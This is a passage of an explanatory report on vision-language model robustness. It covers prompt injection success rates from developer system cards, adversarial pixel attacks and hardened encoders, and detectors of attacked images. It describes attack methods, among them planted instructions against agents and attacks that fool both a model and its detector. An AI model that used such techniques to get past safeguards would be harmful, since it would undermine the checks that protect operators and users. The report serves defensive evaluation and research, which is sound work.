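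If a company's honest employees file 1,000 claims, it has the same 63% chance of at least one misreading, and on average it pays for one mistake. An attacker can resubmit the photo that worked, so the first success may be worth much more than one overpayment.

Real attempts are rarely independent and equally likely to succeed, so the average success rate of a single attempt can't predict the result of many. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success in half of a test's scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average is 1%, and with $p=0.01$ the formula gives an 87% chance of at least one success after 200 attempts at a scenario. The correct average is 49%, because attempts never succeed in half of the scenarios. However, an attacker who learns from failed attempts can do better than the formula predicts.

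VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that show a similar pattern. When the model used software through a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Eight independent attempts at 17.8% each would reach 79%, so most of the later attempts must have added very little. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, which suggests that the test may have used only a few scenarios. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. The same model can therefore look secure or quite vulnerable, depending on where it works and how many attempts the attacker gets.

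### Why a weak attack makes a system look secure

Computing the worst-case error of a large model exactly is infeasible in practice because, as Ford and colleagues note, it requires solving an NP-hard problem for every test image. Testers instead run an attack and record the failures it finds. Any failures the attack misses make the measured robust accuracy higher than the true one.

Combining several attacks gives a more accurate estimate of a model's robustness. If one attack fools a model on 20 of 100 images and another fools it on 20 others, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 80%. The true robust accuracy is at most 60%, because an attacker can use whichever method works on each image.

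Testing a model only with weak attacks can greatly overstate its resistance. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the older single-encoder method succeeded against GPT-6 Astra at most 3% of the time, while their stronger method succeeded 60% of the time.

Ford and colleagues also examined defenses that had made attacks fail without making the model much better, such as compressing the image, reducing its number of colors, and randomly resizing and padding it. Earlier work had shown that these defenses left the attacker's software without a usable gradient, so the search for an error stalled even though errors were still nearby. Testing on images with added random noise is a useful check because it needs no gradient, and the defended models did no better on this test than undefended ones. As of 2019, the researchers knew of hundreds of papers on defenses but only one whose robustness figures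 a third party had confirmed.

A fixed collection of attacks goes out of date as developers train their models to resist them. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI uses prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. It acknowledges that those earlier models are therefore expected to score worse, so the comparison exaggerates how much the new model has improved. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data, which makes the new model's score more informative. It also runs attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. When an attacker gets $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This comes closer to a worst-case measure, but the result still depends on how good the attackers are.

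### From random noise to the nearest error

Testing a model on images with random noise measures its ordinary reliability, but it can also help predict how small a successful attack could be. Ford and colleagues define both kinds of robustness in terms of the error set, which contains every image the model gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly damaged image falls outside this set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that an ordinary image is more than some distance $\epsilon$ from the nearest image in the set.

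The connection is exact if the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Take an image that the model reads correctly, with color values between 0 and 1, and add Gaussian noise, which moves every value by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part also has standard deviation $\sigma$, no matter how many color values the image has. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies cross the boundary, the distance to it is

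$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\mu$. For a 1% error rate this value is about −2.33, so with $\sigma=0.1$ the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

The noise is much longer than that. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each color value, which for noise on $n$ values is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. A 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 values, so the typical length is $0.1\times 388$, or about 39. Noise of this length causes an error once in a hundred tries, while a change just over 0.23 long causes one every time if it points in the right direction. If all the values mattered equally, an attacker could cross the boundary by changing about 15% of them by one level out of 255.

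In this account, accidental and adversarial errors come from the same set of inputs that the model gets wrong. Random noise sometimes produces an input in this set, while an attack searches for the one closest to the original image. Because an image has so many values, any model that makes occasional mistakes in heavy noise will also make some on images very close to the original, so no special flaw is needed to explain why tiny deliberate changes work.

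Moving errors farther from an image is hard. For the nearest error to be 0.5 away, the error rate at the same noise level would have to fall from 1% to about one in 3.5 million. Confirming that rate for a single image would require testing about ten million noisy copies without an error.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos. They found the noise level at which a classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances they measured were close to the formula's predictions. One classifier mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photo for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189.

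When the attack could aim for any wrong answer, though, it found an image only 0.024 from the panda photo, and the classifier labeled that image an indri, a type of lemur. The prediction for one wrong answer can therefore badly underestimate the danger from all of them together. The formula can also overestimate the danger. A classifier of handwritten digits trained to resist small changes became more resistant to them but no more accurate in random noise, so its boundary cannot have been close to flat.

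A theorem about Gaussian noise limits how far the typical noisy copy of an image can be from an error, whatever the shape of the error boundary. If a model gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong at $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of the copies must have an error within a distance of about 0.23. A flat boundary is the best case for the model, because any other shape with the same error rate puts the typical noisy copy at the same distance from an error or closer. The theorem does not guarantee that the clean image is this close to an error.

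An operator also cannot put an overall error rate into the formula, because the 1% has to be the error rate on noisy copies of one particular image. If a model misreads one receipt in a hundred every time and never misreads the others, its overall error rate is 1%, but the formula gives no distance for the other 99. Ford and colleagues tested classifiers, not models that write answers. Their result concerns small changes to pixels, so the distance is irrelevant when an attacker prints a command in plain letters.

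### What developers publish

The vision section of the GPT-6 Astra card reports a score for how safely the model responds to requests that combine text and images to ask for something forbidden. A model could score well on this even if it misread ordinary documents such as receipts. Google DeepMind's scores for Gemma 4 on infographics and document pages measure misreading, but those tests involve no attacker, so neither set of scores can substitute for the other.

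OpenAI also measured how often agents cause accidental harm when using browsers and workplace software. The tasks included ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items that made mistakes more likely. GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized transaction or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rates were 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, so these rates are not estimates of how often such accidents happen to users.

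The closest thing to a common measure of resistance to attack is a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used it to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The Decoder took the following Claude figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
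| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Comparisons within one company's results are fairly safe, but comparisons between companies are less so because the attacks and safeguards may have differed. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from competitions in early 2026 and tested a version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. The gap between 8.5% and 2.0% is still large enough to be some evidence that Claude Opus 5 resists these attacks better.

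The 8.5% is an average over the harmful behaviors that the attackers wanted, not the share of the 1,810 attacks that worked. Like the rates that Jones and colleagues measured over three runs, it could come from a small chance of success for every behavior or from a few behaviors that attackers can always produce. An operator would limit the number of attempts in the first case and block certain actions in the second.

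In OpenAI's own automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of planted instructions, up from 96.23%. This is a rate per query, so it looks far better than a rate within 15 attempts would. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic reported that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. According to The Decoder, this holds only with Auto Mode on. Even if the scenarios were independent, zero successes in 129 would only show with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below about 2.3%, and only for attacks like those tested. Anthropic has since released newer models. It also tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for prompt injection, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in the November card for that model's successor.

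One comparison that includes Google's models comes from Anthropic, a competitor. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of 14 models on a different Gray Swan benchmark. Within 100 attempts, attacks succeeded up to 75.6% of the time on Gemini models and 4.8% of the time on Mythos Preview. The summary is not entirely reliable, since it gives Mythos Preview's rate for a single attempt as 0.1% in one place and 0.6% in another. These results cannot be ranked with the figures for 15 attempts because the test used different attacks and allowed more attempts.

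None of these prompt injection rates is for images alone. Some of the tests include agents that work from screenshots, but the results combine them with coding and other tasks in which the attack arrives as text. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that some models followed the same command much less often in page images than in text. An operator whose users upload photographs would therefore need to rerun the attacks with the commands inside the photographs.

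## Whether protection against one kind of failure helps against the other

Training a model to resist attacks may also reduce some accidental errors. Some support for this comes from Ford and colleagues, who found that random noise and small deliberate changes lead to the same set of errors. But accidental errors also come from unusual scenes, misleading labels and false expectations, and training a model to ignore tiny pixel changes can make some of these errors more common.

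### Hardening an image encoder

The standard defense against small pixel changes is adversarial training. The developer attacks the current model to find the most damaging allowed change to each training image, adjusts the model to handle the changed image correctly, and repeats. Training a large encoder this way from the start takes a lot of computation, so early work on CLIP used adversarial fine-tuning, which briefly continues training the finished encoder on attacked images.

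The first such method for CLIP, TeCoA, leaves the text encoder unchanged and trains the image encoder on ImageNet. Write $\phi(z)$ for the encoder's vector for an image $z$, and $\psi_k$ for the text vector of category $k$. For an image $x$ of category $y$, TeCoA minimizes

$$\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi_k)}}.$$

The loss is small only if even the worst allowed version of the image still matches its own category best.

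Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two problems with this training. It uses only ImageNet's categories, so it can distort the vectors for everything else. It also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6) count as identical, even though a language model receives different numbers from each.

Their own method, FARE, uses no labels. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, $\phi_0$, and minimizes

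$$\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\rVert^2,$$

so that the new encoder's vector for an attacked image stays close to the old encoder's vector for the clean one. A developer can then put the new encoder into a VLM such as LLaVA without retraining the projection or the language model. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation that went into the original CLIP.

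The table shows results for encoders hardened against changes of up to 4 color levels, the same limit as the attacks. The hallucination score comes from asking LLaVA, with each encoder, whether an object is present, and higher scores are better.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | 13 other image sets, clean | 13 other image sets, attacked | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 84.5 |
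| TeCoA | 75.2% | 54.2% | 31.9% | 72.2 |
| FARE | 70.4% | 61.1% | 32.4% | 76.3 |

An attack that made ordinary LLaVA write the attacker's chosen sentence every time never succeeded against versions hardened with either method. But both methods caused more errors on images that nobody had attacked. A developer who tested TeCoA only on ImageNet would have missed the increase.

The loss was large on questions that require reading words in a picture, the task closest to reading receipts. Without an attack, LLaVA's accuracy on these questions fell from 37.1% to 27.6% with FARE and to 20.7% with TeCoA. Under attack, standard LLaVA got none of them right and the FARE version got 10.9%. If all errors count equally, FARE does better than standard LLaVA only when attackers supply more than $9.5/(9.5+10.9)$, or about 47%, of the images.

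### An audit of 22 models

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested hardened encoders on problems other than small pixel changes. It covered 22 models: four standard CLIP models, six hardened ones (four FARE and two TeCoA), four versions of SigLIP2, four of PaliGemma 2 (which joins a SigLIP encoder to a language model) and four of BLIP-2 (an older VLM design).

The researchers used three kinds of difficult image: images from ImageNet-A, pictures with misleading words, and pictures made by an image generator. The pictures with misleading words included RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photos of objects with wrong labels physically attached. For the generated pictures, the researchers wrote prompts such as a request for green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. Over eight generations, an algorithm kept the prompts whose pictures most often fooled a classifier,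 recombined them and changed some words. The resulting images of animals fooled the classifier more than 84% of the time.

Hardened CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, below standard CLIP on both. Standard CLIP also did poorly on the generated animals, scoring only 38.25%. SigLIP2 did best overall at classifying images, answering questions and outlining objects.

Jia and colleagues call all three sets "natural adversarial", but people made two of them to mislead models. They stuck wrong labels on the objects in RTA-100 and used an algorithm to search for the animal prompts. The RTA-100 result therefore shows that hardening a model against one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. Only ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photos, though researchers chose them for being hard to classify.

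Still, the drop on ImageNet-A is strong evidence that hardening can make accidental errors more common. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured it for individual encoders in *Double Visual Defense*. OpenAI's CLIP got 70.8% of the ImageNet-A photos right, compared with 23.7% for FARE and 19.8% for TeCoA, both hardened versions of CLIP. ImageNet-A uses ImageNet's own categories, so unfamiliar categories cannot explain the loss. On ObjectNet, another set of difficult photos, accuracy fell from 68.9% for CLIP to 43.9% for FARE and 39.6% for TeCoA.

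SigLIP2's success is harder to interpret because it differs from CLIP in both training data and training objective, and the audit did not separate their effects. For question answering, the encoders were also attached to different language models. Jia and colleagues ran no pixel attacks, so their results do not show that SigLIP2 would resist one.

### How much of the trade-off is unavoidable

Some conflict between accuracy and resistance to attack is unavoidable when the detail that matters is very faint. Suppose a faded receipt has paper at a brightness of 250 and print at 242. An attacker who may change each value by up to 4 levels can darken the paper and lighten the print until both are 246 and the total disappears. The same attacker can turn a blank piece of paper into the same uniform gray. A model that resists all such changes would have to read the total in one case and report a blank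 in the other, from identical images. Because this is impossible, a model must either fail to read some faded print or remain vulnerable to some of these changes. Dark print on white paper creates no such conflict, because a change of 4 levels can't hide the print.

Most of the losses from TeCoA and FARE seem to come from training with little compute on a narrow set of images. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a new encoder, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the beginning, using about a billion captioned web pictures. Adversarial training typically takes five to ten times as much compute as ordinary training, and theirs took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

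LLaVA with ΔCLIP scored slightly below standard LLaVA at the same image size, with 45.1% against 46.1% on reading words in clean pictures and 84.8 against 85.9 on hallucination. Under attacks of up to 4 levels, it got 29.8% of the reading questions right. By the same calculation as for FARE, it would be the better choice if attackers supplied more than roughly 3% of images. But on ImageNet-A, ΔCLIP scored 46.1%, well below the 77.5% of OpenAI's encoder at that image size. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's private training data helps on this test. Another standard CLIP, trained on public data, scored 46.5%.

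The trade-off returned when the researchers also trained the whole VLM against changes of up to 8 levels. In their main tests, this raised accuracy on reading questions from 17.7% to 22.5% under attacks of that size, but lowered it from 42.7% to 38.2% on clean pictures.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that the kind of pre-training matters as well as its scale. Encoders trained on attacked images with captions worked much better in a VLM than encoders trained only on attacked ImageNet photos. Adversarial training of a VLM with an ordinary encoder made it worse on both clean and attacked images. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried the same approach, their model failed completely.

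Detailed captions may also improve the methods that need less compute. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that TeCoA overfits to its short category labels, and that fine-tuning with detailed captions improves both clean accuracy and resistance to attacks. Researchers are still working on preserving the original encoder's abilities. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the original text encoder to limit how far fine-tuning moves each image's vector.

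### Larger models and longer reasoning

Making a model generally more capable reduces ordinary errors but protects much less against pixel attacks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) write in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that scaling up pre-training without adversarial training has improved robustness little, if at all. GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, was still vulnerable to the transfer attack by Zhao and colleagues.

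Longer reasoning looked more promising. Zaremba and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 models more time to reason, without training them on the attacks. When web pages contained planted instructions, more reasoning reduced the attack success rate to zero in most settings. A version of o1 that accepts images also generally became more accurate with more reasoning on ImageNet-A and on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. On the altered pictures, however, the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%, according to McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*.

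McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't help much if the encoder has already lost the relevant information. They had models answer questions about pictures directly, then describe the same pictures before answering, and compared the results.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
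| LLaVA-1.5 with FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| LLaVA trained against attacks throughout | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |

The two large models chose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30, so the two groups' scores aren't directly comparable. But size did not protect the large models, since both lost more than half their accuracy under attack.

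Reasoning helped standard LLaVA about half as much on attacked pictures as on clean ones, while the hardened versions kept the full benefit. With only 200 pictures, the difference between a gain of 6.5 points and one of 9.5 is weak evidence by itself, but a test on InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, supports the pattern. Thousands of reasoning tokens per image improved its accuracy on attacked pictures substantially only after the researchers hardened its encoder with FARE.

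In one example, standard LLaVA described an attacked picture of an American coot, a black water bird, as an abstract picture of a person swimming. When the researchers gave that description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it chose "seashore" however long it reasoned. The most hardened model described a black bird, possibly a duck, and from that description Claude reached the right answer with long reasoning but not with short reasoning.

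These results concern pixels. Reasoning can help more against planted instructions, because the model can read them correctly and still not follow them. Reasoning can also cause accidental errors. In *PVFH-Bench*, it made the models more likely to accept a false premise.

### Asking the same question several ways

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) proposes a defense that requires no training and works with commercial models. A language model that never sees the image rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions. The VLM answers all fifteen. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote among the resulting five answers determines the final one.

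Voting helps if the five answers fail for different reasons. If each is wrong 30% of the time, independently and in the same way, the majority is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}0.3^k\,0.7^{5-k}\approx 0.16.$$

If all five depend on the same unreadable digit, the error rate stays at 30%, so PDA can't recover a total hidden by glare. There is also little reason to expect it to stop a planted command, because the command is in the picture every time the VLM answers.

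PDA considerably improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance against pixel changes of up to 2 levels. The table's two test sets are VQA-v2, which has general questions about photos, and ImageNet-D, which has generated pictures of objects in unusual settings.

| Defense | VQA-v2, clean | VQA-v2, attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
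| TeCoA | 78.7% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| FARE | 82.8% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

PDA did not give the best results on every test. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, it slightly lowered clean accuracy on VQA-v2, from 88.6% to 87.9%, and FARE scored higher on attacked ImageNet-D pictures, with 62.5% compared with PDA's 56.6%.

Xu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. These lowered PDA's accuracy by at most five points. But the attack designed to counter both the rewriting and the splitting did less damage on VQA-v2 than the attacks designed to counter only one of them, which suggests that it was weaker than it could have been. The basic attack may have been weak too. At a limit of 4 levels, it left undefended LLaVA with 42% accuracy on VQA-v2, while the attack by Schlarmann and colleagues left it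 with none. The two studies' clean scores differ, so their tests were not identical, but a stronger attack might well reduce PDA's advantage.

PDA also raised commercial models' scores on altered ImageNet-D pictures, which the researchers had prepared using LLaVA. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 67% to 76%. But PDA also raised LLaVA's score on unaltered ImageNet-D pictures by 13 points, so much of GPT-5's gain may come from better ordinary accuracy rather than resistance to the attack.

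The full method took 15.5 seconds per picture on the larger LLaVA, compared with 4.5 seconds without a defense. A faster version, which only rewrites the question and takes a vote, took 5.5 seconds. On the smaller LLaVA, this version matched the full method on attacked ImageNet-D pictures but lost most of the full method's gain on VQA-v2.

### Measures that help with both

Misleading text is the best case for a single fix that reduces both accidental errors and adversarial attacks. A model receives the same pixels whether someone stores sugar in an old coffee jar or labels a jar of sugar "coffee" to fool the model, so training it to rely less on printed words should prevent both failures. SigLIP2's results suggest that an encoder can resist misleading text better without losing ordinary accuracy. Hardening CLIP against pixel changes did not achieve this, and Jia and colleagues found in heat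 maps of what influenced the encoders that hardened CLIP was still sensitive to misleading text.

Large-scale adversarial pre-training is the best-supported way to make a model more resistant to pixel attacks while keeping most of its ordinary accuracy. It can also make longer reasoning useful on attacked images as well as clean ones. Only developers can do this pre-training, but operators who use a commercial model can try PDA, which improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images in most tests. They should first check that it helps on their own images.

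Randomly altering each image before the model processes it is cheaper than hardening the model. Malik and colleagues found that strong random alterations raised an ordinary VLM's accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of hardened models, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. However, their attacker knew the model but not the alterations. Ford and colleagues' results also give reason to distrust random resizing and padding as a defense. Such alterations could also make small print harder to read. In *VLM-RobustBench*, resampling caused the largest accuracy losses on unattacked images, so an operator who adds it to protect an expense assistant could pay more wrong claims.

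## Telling an attack from an honest mistake on a single input

PDA and hardened encoders are meant to produce the right answer even when an image has been attacked. A detector is meant to recognize the attacked image so that software can reject it or send it to a person. An adversarial detector scores each image on how much it resembles an attack and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An out-of-distribution detector works the same way but scores how much the image differs from the model's training data. An operator investigating a reading of 78.00 has the harder task of telling an altered receipt from one with glare on it.

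Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance as its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 100% is perfect, and 50% is no better than chance. Below 50%, attacked images usually get less suspicious scores than clean ones.

### What a detector can observe

The model's confidence is the easiest signal to get because the model already computes it. Confidence is often low when the model makes an honest mistake, but an attack that keeps raising the probability of a wrong answer can push it close to 1.

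A detector can also use an image's position in embedding space. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an image's vector lies from the vectors of clean reference images. One version of the score is the average distance to the ten nearest reference vectors. In image-search tests on two CLIP models, its AUC was above 99%. On ALBEF, a model that merges image and text into a joint representation, the AUC was only 55% to 57% when the attack targeted that representation. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also prove that attacked images lie farther from clean ones on average, but the proof assumes that an attack moves the vector well outside the region where clean images lie.

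Attention patterns show which parts of the input a model draws on as it processes each token. *PIP* (2024) describes a detector that asks the model an irrelevant question about the image, such as "Is there a clock?", and classifies the resulting attention pattern. It caught more than 98% of attacked images, and more than 90% of its alarms were correct. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector could have wrongly flagged up to about 11% of the clean ones. The method needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services generally don't provide.

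The last signal is stability under small changes. The detector slightly rotates, blurs or compresses the image and checks whether the answer changes, since a finely tuned attack may stop working when the image is altered. However, *VALD* (2026), which describes a defense based on altered copies, warns that the same error can appear in every copy, as it would if glare hid a digit.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared several of these signals on 14 ordinary image classifiers. The classifiers had learned the ten categories of CIFAR-10, so photos of house numbers and other kinds of objects were unfamiliar to them. The table gives the AUC for separating each group of images from ordinary test images.

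| Signal | Attacked, up to 2 color levels | Attacked, up to 8 levels | House numbers | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 37% | 2% | 89% | 85% |
| Instability under six mild changes | 83% | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| Distance from clean images in embedding space | 72% | 88% | 89% | 80% |

Instability and distance both flagged unfamiliar images about as well as attacked ones, so neither is much use for telling the two apart. Adding confidence might help, because the classifiers had low confidence on the unfamiliar images and very high confidence on the attacked ones. But some honest mistakes also come with high confidence. On images with random noise, the classifiers' average confidence was 38 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and answers that changed after blurring were more likely to be wrong. A grainy photo taken in a dark restaurant could therefore produce the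 same combination of high confidence and instability as an attack.

### A detector built on 70 general prompts

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) combine several of these signals in a detector for CLIP-type models. They wrote 70 general prompts in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. These prompts are separate from the labels the model chooses from when it classifies an image.

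CLIP turns the image $x$ into a vector $z(x)$ of length 1 and does the same for every prompt. If the prompt vectors are the rows of a matrix $Z$, then

$$s(x)=Z\,z(x)$$

is a list of 70 cosine similarities, one for each prompt. An attack that makes CLIP label a ship as a frog has to move the image's vector, which also changes its similarity to prompts about scenes, food and people.

The software reduces this list to 43 numbers. For each of the seven categories, it calculates the total positive similarity, the average, the spread and the highest value, which gives 28 numbers. Two more measure how evenly the similarity is distributed across categories and how far the strongest category leads the next.

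Eight more come from a network that links each prompt to the prompts closest to it in meaning. One of them is

$$E(x)=\sum_{(i,j)}A_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)^2,$$

where the sum covers all linked pairs and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link. If an image matched "truck" well but "van" badly, that pair would add to $E$. The other seven measure where such mismatches occur and how much the similarities change when the software smooths them across the links.

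Two numbers measure how unusual the responses in the two strongest categories are compared with those of clean training images. Two more measure stability, using three copies of the image with small shifts, mild blur or slight changes in contrast. The last number is the length of the image's vector before scaling. A small neural network trained on clean and attacked images combines all 43 numbers into one score.

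Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on three image collections, three CLIP-type models and five types of attack. Its AUC ranged from 91% to 99.95% when it was trained and tested on the same type of attack, and from 90% to 99.8% when it was trained only on projected gradient attacks and tested on the other four types. One of those four warps the image slightly instead of changing its colors, so the detector had learned something more general than one attack's pixel pattern.

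The detector did worse when the attacker took it into account. Its average AUC across three types of attack fell to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another collection of small photos. The four distance-based detectors in the same test averaged between 65% and 75%.

An operator can't tell from an AUC how many alarms to expect. In the one setting where Vashagh and Razavi-Far give this detail, the detector caught 92.85% of attacks while raising false alarms on 5% of clean images. With the category statistics alone, it caught 74.1%, and adding the two stability numbers raised this to 88.25%. The full detector took about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a confidence check. The extra computation doesn't always improve detection. On the Tiny-ImageNet images, the confidence check was slightly better than the full detector against four of the five attacks on one of the models.

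### Attacked images compared with difficult ones

All of these results compare attacked images with clean ones, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave real-world distribution shifts to future work. Suppose a detector gives every clean image a score of 1 and every attacked or blurred image a score of 5. Its AUC is 100% for attacked against clean images but 50%, no better than chance, for attacked against blurred ones. An operator who read only the first figure would wrongly expect the detector to show whether the 78.00 receipt was an attack or an honest mistake.

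This gap in testing goes back to at least 2021, when *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* listed several earlier detectors that had not been tested on randomly noisy images. Detectors designed to flag unfamiliar images don't fill the gap, because they are inconsistent at finding attacks. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used one as an attack detector, its AUC ranged from 34% to 97%, depending on the model, the images and the attack.

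Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, tried to recognize fake portraits altered to get past deepfake detectors. They cropped each image in three ways, recorded how the verdicts of eight detectors changed, and trained a classifier on the resulting 24 numbers. In small tests, the classifier separated attacked images from unattacked ones with an AUC of 98%, and from JPEG-compressed real photos with an AUC of 95%.

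They then ran it on a competition's test set of 24,404 images. It falsely flagged 87.2% of the most heavily compressed images and 6.7% of the most lightly compressed. The compression levels are estimates because the organizers had not published how they processed the images. In a separate check, compressing 20 real photos shifted the eight verdicts in almost the same pattern as an attack, which supports the explanation.

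Their next method, based on distances in embedding space, perfectly separated attacked images from both real and compressed ones in a pilot with 100 images of each kind. At full scale, it caught none of the 1,002 attacked images that the researchers made themselves. The larger test set was more varied, which changed the typical distances, so the pilot's threshold no longer worked.

A third method smooths the image with a small filter and measures how much a deepfake detector's output changes. With the best of six detectors, the AUC was between 81% and 98% on uncompressed images. At a JPEG quality of 70 or below, none of the filter combinations tested gave a usable signal. A combination of measurements on another detector separated attacked images from moderately compressed ones with an AUC of 99.8%, but it would need recalibration for each detector and image source. An expense company would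 find that hard to maintain because employees' receipt photos come from many phones and apps.

Jain, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning the Chaos*, trained a detector to sort face photos into originals, attacked images and images with accidental noise. On a large collection of celebrity photos, it correctly sorted at least 99.5% of the originals and attacked images and 91% to 99.6% of the noisy ones. But the model under attack, which labeled faces as male or female, was still right on about 98% of the noisy photos, so very few of them caused honest mistakes. The detector had therefore learned to tell two kinds of noise apart, which is close to what an operator needs but not the same as telling attacks from honest mistakes.

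Other studies report mixed results on how harmless damage affects detectors. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 99% in a test with one kind of random noise. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on clean images gave 17.5% on images with strong random noise, even though the noise had not changed the model's answers. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) acknowledges that noise and compression can cause false alarms, and reports that training the detector on harmless examples greatly reduces them, though this helps only with the kinds of damage the developer included.

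Judging many images together is easier than judging one. In *USAD* (2026), a detector tested on batches of 50 images caught every attacked batch and falsely flagged fewer than 10% of batches from a new collection of ordinary photos. An operator could use such a test to notice that something had changed in a week's uploads, but not to identify the cause of one wrong payment.

### Attackers who know the detector

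An attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool it and the model at the same time. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, did this to ten published detectors and defeated all of them. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One of the ten used a separate neural network to recognize attacks. On handwritten digits, it classified 98% of images correctly when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with an extra category for "attack", and searched for changes that led to the wrong digit without triggering that category. They succeeded every time. On small color photos, the detector failed even against attackers who didn't know about it. When it caught 70% of attacks, it also flagged 40% of clean images.

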